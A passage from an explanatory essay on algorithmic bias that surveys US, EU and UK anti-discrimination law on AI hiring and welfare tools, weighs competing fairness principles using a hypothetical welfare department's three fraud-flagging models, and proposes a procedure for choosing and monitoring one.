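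The end of the yearly reports may matter more than the end of the four-fifths rule, because people can still compare selection rates without the rule, but they need the figures to do so. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes how investigators used the reports to decide which employers to look at first. Lucas argues that companies misused the data to favour some groups, and that the EEOC can still subpoena it. But a subpoena helps only once investigators have reason to suspect a particular employer.

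On 17 September, 14 state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool", say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and promise to keep enforcing their own states' laws. Their guidance creates no new legal duties and binds courts no more than the Justice Department's opinion does, but it shows companies what to expect from the officials who enforce state law.

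Some state and local rules go further than federal law ever did. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish selection rates or scores by sex and race. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. A national employer therefore can't treat the federal retreat as permission to stop testing its hiring tools for bias.

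### *Mobley v. Workday*

In a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, so a software supplier may be liable as well as its customers.

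On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' newer claims to proceed, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. She made three main decisions:

- California's discrimination law can apply even when the applicants and the jobs are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.
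- The plaintiffs can argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history.
- She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions, that it tests them for harm to protected groups, and that they look only at qualifications. The last point does not answer the claim about proxies. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

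Much of the case would survive even if courts adopted the Justice Department's opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel deliberately left age discrimination aside, and the disability and California claims rest on other laws. The federal race and sex claims would be more likely to fail. Lin's ruling on California law could have wide effects if higher courts uphold it, because many AI suppliers are headquartered in the state.

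### "Unbiased" AI in federal contracts, and Colorado's retreat

The federal government has its own definition of unbiased AI for the language models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

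The order criticises a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini did with America's founding fathers. It requires models to be accurate and neutral, but does not require equal outcomes or error rates between groups. A model could meet both requirements and still rate résumés from one group lower. The order applies only to federal purchases, so a company may sell other customers a model that does not comply.

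Colorado tried to regulate discrimination by AI more directly. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. In another order in December 2025, Trump objected that the law might force models to produce false results. The objection depends on the recorded labels being accurate, which is often disputed. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and instead requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

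### The European Union's AI Act

EU equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer can justify a rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Applicants don't have to prove intent.

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some police work as high-risk. Article 10 requires the companies that develop them to:

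- use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors
- examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

A separate article requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the model. Predictive policing software has this problem when it learns from data collected on patrols it recommended.

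The Act does not specify statistical parity, equalised odds or any other fairness measure, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. A developer must look for bias and act on what it finds, but has to choose which gaps to reduce. Even accurate, representative data would not remove historical bias.

Testing for bias often requires data that European privacy law restricts. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so developers can test for bias by sex or age more easily. The AI Act makes an exception that lets developers process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data,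 keep it from other parties, delete it when the work is finished and record why they needed it.

Amendments agreed in 2026 extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI, while keeping the test of strict necessity. They also postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, developers of hiring tools do not have to meet Article 10, but using a biased tool can still break equality law.

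### Proportionality and the public sector duty in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination. A rule that applies to everyone is illegal if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Judges ask whether the rule serves the aim, whether something less harmful would achieve it, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the harm.

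The last question makes British law stricter than the Justice Department's reading of Title VII. A British tribunal can weigh a tool's slightly lower accuracy against a large reduction in harm to one group. Under the Justice Department's reading, an American employer could reject the same tool simply because it was less effective.

Claimants also don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a test required for promotion at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants could rely on the statistical disparity without identifying its cause, though the employer could still try to justify the test. This matters for complex models because an applicant can seldom find out which features lowered their score.

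Lowering the pass mark for one group is normally direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only for age. But the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group when two candidates are equally qualified, as long as it decides case by case. British data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about the individuals concerned.

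Public bodies must also meet the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from checking.

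The duty governs how a public body decides but does not dictate the result. It required the police chiefs to consider seriously how the lower threshold for face searches would affect the people most likely to be wrongly matched, but it would not have forced them to keep the higher one.

### One hiring tool under three legal systems

The table applies these rules to the private employer whose tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women.

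| | Must | May | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | Justify the tool as job-related if an applicant proves it caused the gap. How strictly is now in dispute | Redesign the tool before using it, or adopt an equally effective one with a smaller gap, though the June opinion makes the motive riskier | Adjust scores or use different cut-offs by sex |
| European Union | Show that the tool is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. From December 2027, its developer must also examine the data for bias and mitigate it | Test results by sex, and use ethnicity or health data to correct bias if strictly necessary | Give women automatic preference, or reuse the sensitive data for other purposes |
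| United Kingdom | Show that the tool is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Monitor results by group, and prefer a woman in a genuine tie if women are under-represented | Lower the pass mark for women |

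## On what principles should an organisation decide which biases to accept?

An organisation can usually choose among several lawful systems, each biased in a different way. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed rival principles for making this choice, which can lead to different decisions even when everybody agrees on the figures.

### Which biases are faults?

Some biases need no correction. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard, which requires treating or representing things alike. They take the idea from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. They prefer it to Danks and London's definition, "deviation from a standard", under which an athlete who fails to qualify for a team would count as biased.

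In their view, a bias that is unacceptable is almost always so for at least one of these reasons:

- **Error bias** makes a system represent the world inaccurately, as an unrepresentative sample does.
- **Unfair inequality bias** gives some people or groups an unfair share of money, attention or anything else the system distributes.
- **Process bias** breaks a valid rule for reaching decisions, such as a rule of logic or the organisation's own stated procedure.

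One bias can be wrong in several ways. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity that promises to rank applications by severity of need and then by distance from its stores. If the charity ranks applications from certain districts last, no matter how severe the need, it breaks its own procedure and may also treat those districts unfairly.

Other biases are worth keeping or even amplifying. A hospital should give more resources to patients at higher risk, although this treats patients unequally. An organisation may also deliberately favour people whom earlier decisions treated unfairly. A bias can improve accuracy by reducing noise. Suppose 3 of a lender's 10 borrowers in a small town default, while the national rate is 5%. The lender will probably predict the town's future defaults better if it assumes a rate well below 30%, although this biases its estimate towards the national average.

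That last kind of bias needs monitoring, because the same pull towards the average made reweighed medical models miss more cases in a minority group. Waters and Honenberger therefore recommend that developers keep looking for a model that is both less biased and less noisy, and check that a useful bias does not cause worse problems elsewhere.

An organisation that finds a harmful bias can eliminate it, mitigate it or, when fairness measures conflict for example, accept it as a "necessary evil". Waters and Honenberger warn against excusing a harmful bias on the grounds that bias is inevitable. Every learning algorithm has to prefer some patterns to others, but that does not mean an employer had to use biased performance reviews.

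Waters and Honenberger's classification helps an organisation work out what is wrong with a system. It is less helpful for choosing between two systems that are unfair to different people, and Waters and Honenberger say they are not offering a single test that settles every case.

### Three models for one welfare department

A hypothetical welfare department is choosing among three models that flag applications for investigation. All three catch the same number of applications with errors, but they differ in how they treat innocent applicants, of whom 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B.

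| | Wrongly flagged in A | Wrongly flagged in B | Total | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 320 (4%) | 240 (12%) | 560 | 8 points |
| Model 2 | 480 (6%) | 180 (9%) | 660 | 3 points |
| Model 3 | 880 (11%) | 220 (11%) | 1,100 | None |

A department that wants the least total harm would choose Model 1. If it wants to protect the worst-served group, it would choose Model 2, because neither group's rate is above 9%. If it wants equal burdens, it would choose Model 3.

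### Least total harm

A needless investigation is bad for anyone, and Model 1 causes the fewest. But group B makes up 20% of innocent applicants and 43% of those Model 1 wrongly flags.

An investigation may do more damage to people in group B, perhaps because they have less money to live on while the department withholds a payment. Someone who wants to minimise total harm can take this into account. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 spares 60 people in B and wrongly flags another 160 in A, so Model 2 does less total harm if a needless investigation is more than 160/60, or about 2.7, times as damaging in B as in A.

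Counting wrongful flags also leaves out later effects. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes statistical parity as a requirement about a very narrow set of short-term consequences, and a count of wrongful flags is limited in the same way. If the investigations discourage eligible people in group B from applying for welfare, the department's figures will not include those people.

### The worst-served group

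*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes choosing the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. Such a model is never worse for any group than one that equalises error rates. If the department could choose a model with an 11% error rate for every group, the minimax model's error rate must be 11% or lower for every group. Model 2, for example, is better than Model 3 for both groups.

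With more than two groups, several models may have the same highest error rate. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks the tie by minimising the second-highest rate, then the third, and so on. By this rule, a model with error rates of 9%, 5% and 4% is better than one with 9%, 8% and 2%.

Following this principle strictly can require very large sacrifices for tiny benefits. Suppose another model wrongly flagged 8.9% of both groups. Compared with Model 2, it would wrongly flag two fewer people in group B and 232 more in group A, yet the principle would require the department to use it. Most people would probably want to limit how much harm to others is acceptable for such a small improvement.

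To set a limit, the department needs to know what it gives up for the protection. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measures this as the change in total harm, which is 100 extra wrongful flags if the department chooses Model 2 over Model 1. It also measures how much an organisation would have to change the number of people it selects to bring total harm back to its previous level. The department could flag fewer applications, but it would miss some real errors.

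### Equal burdens

Amsterdam treated needless investigations as a burden that groups should share equally. Equal rates are easy to explain and may help people in group B trust the department. But Model 3 is a case of levelling down, because Model 2 is better for both groups. Compared with Model 1, Model 3 wrongly flags only 20 fewer people in B but 560 more in A.

Equal error rates are easier to defend when they benefit somebody. If the department could find a model that wrongly flagged 7.5% of each group, it would flag 750 innocent people, 90 more than Model 2, but group B's rate would fall from 9% to 7.5%. People who favour equality and people who favour the worst-served group would both support it.

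### One rule for everyone

Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter (2022), in *AI Fairness*, distinguish a "neutral" approach, which gives people with the same qualifications the same score, from a "positive" approach, which adjusts scores to make up for past injustice. Two of the three worked at Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *AI Fairness* recommends neutral models because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a gap between groups is due to injustice. Adjusting a whole group's scores can also harm disadvantaged people in the group that is better off on average. Where the law allows positive adjustments, the paper recommends that the organisation make them in a separate, recorded step after the model has produced its scores.

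Their own example shows why a neutral rule may not be enough. A university knows less about foreign applicants' qualifications, so it makes more mistakes about them and admits more who later fail. Because its labels are selective, it sees those failures but not the good applicants it turned away. Foreign applicants are just as good in the example, but the university concludes that they are weaker and starts rejecting more of them. Nobody has been prejudiced, and the university may have applied the same rule to everyone throughout.

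The principle of "one rule for everyone" also doesn't settle which model the welfare department should use. It rules out separate thresholds for A and B, but each of the three models could give people with the same details the same score and apply the same threshold to everyone.

### Should the organisation sort people at all?

In *Fair-Enough AI*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) think an organisation should first ask whether it needs to distinguish between people. The alternative, which they call pooling, is to treat everybody in a group alike or use a queue or a lottery. For example, the US government awards some visas by lottery, and American health insurers cannot legally take existing illnesses into account. Pooling makes sense when people hardly differ in the relevant way, or when the available measures of merit or need are too unreliable to tell them apart.

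The welfare department could investigate a random 7% of applications. It would investigate about 700 innocent people, far fewer than under Model 3, and at the same rate in both groups. But it would find only about 7% of the applications with errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how many of them the models would catch.

Some opponents would reject a model whatever its error rates, because they think a machine should not make such decisions or that the purpose is wrong. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, considered an algorithm disproportionate because so few applications were fraudulent. An organisation should answer this objection before comparing models. But rejecting a model leaves the decision with caseworkers, who may also be biased.

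### Is a considered trade-off "fair enough"?

Bambauer and Zarsky do not rank the remaining principles. They imagine a court choosing among three risk scores. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk of Black and male defendants. Option B has equal errors across groups but is slightly less accurate for everyone. Option C combines A's accuracy with B's equal errors but needs more sensitive personal data. Unless the law sets a priority, they would accept almost any conscientious choice as "fair enough", provided the system has no needless flaws. A flaw is needless if the developer could fix it without making the system significantly worse in another respect, such as accuracy, privacy or openness to manipulation.

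Governments ask for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without saying which should take priority, so a critic can attack any system for whatever it gave up. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of the complaint about Upstart's prices for a hypothetical Howard graduate. They ask whether the charge of racial bias would hold if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of a mostly White university with similar entry scores and career prospects.

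"Fair enough" is a useful rule for regulators deciding whom to punish, because it gives developers some certainty and concentrates criticism on mistakes they could have avoided. But it permits too much to guide an organisation choosing between models. The welfare department could defend all three of its models, even Model 3, which has higher error rates than Model 2 for both groups. Model 3 has a smaller gap between the groups, so its higher error rates don't have to count as a needless flaw if equality is one of the department's aims.

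The rule also allows an organisation to choose whatever suits it and write a careful justification. The British police chiefs chose their face-matching threshold deliberately, but without hearing from the people it could harm. "Fair enough" would be a more demanding standard if a conscientious decision had to include evidence from those people.

### Compared with what?

People often defend a biased system by pointing out that humans are biased too. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared New York City judges with an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would miss a court date. In a simulation, the algorithm could either cut missed court dates by 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

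The study used records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2017, working-paper version). The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date. The judges also seemed inconsistent. A model trained to imitate their decisions did better than the judges did, presumably because it left out the effects of mood and irrelevant details.

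Court records show whether defendants miss court dates only if judges release them, so the researchers used similar released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. But judges may have noticed something that the records omit, such as a gang tattoo. As an extreme test, the researchers assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed a court date. The algorithm still cut missed dates by roughly 14%, or jailing by roughly 19%.

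Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed at the same release rate, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers stopped the algorithm from jailing more Black or Hispanic people than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Stricter limits reduced the minority share below the judges' figure and still cut missed court dates. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that similar adjustments by the government could be unconstitutional, so a court might not be allowed to impose such limits.

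The study's main weakness is that no judge used the algorithm. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, objected that there was "virtually no evidence" of how such tools affect jailing, crime or racial gaps in practice. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) adds that researchers have to simplify and narrow a problem such as bail to study it.

Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made judges consider risk scores. In the following months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By early 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges had returned to their old habits. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, Stevenson also found that while the scores were influencing judges, arrests of people awaiting trial rose, although arrests for violent crime fell slightly, and the racial gap did not narrow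 much.

Judges may also respond to a score differently depending on the defendant's wealth. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary cases. Seeing a risk score lowered the chance that they would jail an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for a poor defendant from 45.8% to 61.2%.

Risk-prediction tools have had mixed results in real courts and parole boards. In a randomised trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a widely used pretrial tool tended to recommend harsher treatment than judges chose when the two disagreed. But according to *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, a forecasting tool used in Pennsylvania's parole decisions reduced both violent and non-violent crime. Judges make mistakes too. At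 least 20% of those in New York City make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan reported by Courthouse News.

An organisation should compare the decisions its staff make now with the decisions the same staff make when using the system. Measuring the system's accuracy alone is not enough, because staff may ignore its advice or follow it selectively.

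It also needs to compare the system with other available systems. Suppose the welfare department's caseworkers wrongly flag 8% of group A and 15% of group B, 940 people in total. Models 1 and 2 are better than the caseworkers for both groups, while Model 3 is worse for group A and in total. This gives the department a good reason to reject Model 3 but no reason to choose Model 1 over Model 2. Being less biased than the current process is a minimum, and it does not justify a bias that another affordable system would avoid.

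### What do people prefer?

Studies of what people consider fair have had varied results. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments on loans. Participants tended to prefer dividing the money in proportion to how likely each applicant was to repay, though the results also gave some support to affirmative action. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) reports that statistical parity best matched people's views, but that they cared more about accuracy than equality when the stakes were high.

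People's views also depend on why they think groups differ. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate models that detected cancer. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined models: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

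Participants preferred equal accuracy unless they saw figures showing that the separate models differed in accuracy, in which case they tended to think it fairer for the combined model to keep the difference. This is odd, because a model that is 88% accurate for both races helps B without harming A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a model was possible. The researchers recruited them through an engineering department, student residences and data science groups, so most had technical backgrounds and their views may not be typical of patients.

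The largest of these studies, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 777 people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific. Each person considered one of four decisions and said how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make it. Some then chose between fairness and accuracy in the automated system.

| Decision | Found a human acceptable | Found an automated system acceptable | Chose accuracy over fairness |
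|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |

In the last column, most people seem willing to accept a good deal of bias, but this may be partly because the survey described bias as favouring people with brown hair, which has none of the history of racial discrimination. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favours" so that participants would feel less pressure to give a respectable answer. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, although in a competition for jobs the effect is much the same.

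The options were also extreme, because participants had to accept "highly incorrect" results to remove the bias completely. The four public programmes that adjusted their thresholds lost almost no precision, and people might answer differently if offered that trade-off. Many participants regarded inaccurate results as unfair in themselves, so those who chose accuracy did not necessarily care less about fairness.

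An organisation can use these studies to learn which harms people worry about, but not to conclude that most applicants would choose Model 1. None of the studies included a question about a choice like the welfare department's, and people's answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Who should decide?

Bambauer and Zarsky regard the choice between kinds of fairness as mainly a policy question rather than a technical one, which suggests that elected lawmakers should make it. They explain that lawmakers tend to avoid the choice because a politician who openly accepts more errors for one group, or less accuracy for everybody, will anger somebody. The decision then falls to developers and managers, who may know the system well but do not suffer from its mistakes.

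An organisation could also convene a citizen panel, whose members could spend several days questioning developers, caseworkers and people who have been investigated, which a 15-minute survey cannot offer. People with experience of a system may also notice harms that its designers missed, and Amsterdam changed its model after hearing from welfare recipients.

One serious objection is that members may misunderstand the technology. Some of Bosri and colleagues' participants believed that an automated system could not be racist and would treat everyone equally. Giving members good evidence and enough time should help, but whoever selects the experts can influence the result.

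The other objection is that the majority on a panel that mirrors the population may outvote the minority. If 80% of the members come from group A and everyone votes for the model that is best for their own group, Model 1 will win easily. Giving each group half the seats would produce a tie. So the panel's composition could decide the outcome before its members hear any evidence.

A panel seems better suited to judging which harms matter and what limits are acceptable than to picking a model by majority vote. The organisation should remain responsible for the final decision and publicly explain any decision to depart from the panel's advice. Otherwise, managers could use the panel to avoid blame, or ignore it as soon as it disagreed with them.

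### A procedure for deciding

People who disagree about the three models can still agree on much of the process for choosing one. All the positions share the steps in the table, although people who oppose any automated system would expect the process to end with the comparison of alternatives. The last column shows what the sides would still dispute.

| Step | What all the positions share | What they dispute |
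|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Say what each kind of mistake does, and to whom | Which harms matter most |
| Choose the measure before seeing results | Write down the measure, the limits and the reasons | Whether to judge by total harm, the worst-served group, the gap or the rule itself |
| Compare alternatives | Include the present process, other models, a lottery and doing nothing | How much accuracy or money to give up |
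| Record the residual bias and who bears it | Report numbers of people and rates for every group | How much bias is acceptable |
| Give a way to appeal | If the system goes ahead, let people challenge and correct mistakes | Whether to give some groups extra help |
| Set conditions for withdrawal | If the system goes ahead, decide in advance what would stop it | Where to set the limits |

**Naming the harm** helps an organisation narrow its choice of measure, and Mittelstadt and colleagues match measures to the mistakes that cause the harm. A hospital mainly concerned about missed cancers should compare false negative rates across groups, while police mainly concerned about misidentifying people should compare false positive rates. The welfare department is worried about needless investigations, so it should start with the false positive rate, but also check whether one group is more likely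 to be overpaid by mistake and face a large debt later.

**Choosing the measure in advance** prevents the department from picking whichever one favours the model it already prefers, since each of its three models is the best by some measure. The department should also decide in advance how to trade one aim against another. For example, it might agree to accept up to three extra wrongful flags in group A for each one it avoids in group B. It would then choose Model 2 over Model 1, because switching to Model 2 adds 2.7 wrongful flags in group A for each one avoided in group B. With a limit of two, it would choose Model 1.

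**Comparing alternatives** includes considering models that have not been built yet. With better data on group B, the department might be able to build one that wrongly flags 4% of A and 7% of B. That would be better for both groups than Model 2 and would make most of the argument unnecessary. If the department has to choose before such a model exists, it can set a date to review the choice.

**The record of residual bias** should be specific enough for an outsider to challenge. For Model 2, the department should record that it wrongly flags 480 people in group A and 180 in group B, which is 160 more in A and 60 fewer in B than under Model 1, and explain why it thinks this is justified. It should also list the groups that were too small to test. An entry such as "The model is 3 points from parity" leaves out most of this information.

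Appeals can correct individual mistakes but may increase the gap between groups. Suppose half of the people Model 2 wrongly flags in group A have the decision reversed on appeal before an investigation begins, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because the forms are in a language they read less well. The rate of wrongful investigations then falls from 6% to 3% in A and from 9% to 7.2% in B. Both groups benefit, but group B's rate is now 2.4 times group A's instead of 1.5 times. The department should therefore record who appeals and who succeeds, and help people who find it hard to appeal.

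**Conditions for withdrawal** need figures, a deadline and somebody with the authority to stop the system. The department might suspend Model 2 if the model wrongly flags more than 12% of innocent applicants in either group for two quarters in a row. To measure this rate, the department would have to check a random sample of unflagged applications as well. The limit should also allow for chance. In a quarter with 500 innocent applicants from group B, a true rate of 9% could easily appear as 6.5% or 11.5%, so a limit of 10% would often stop a model that had not changed.
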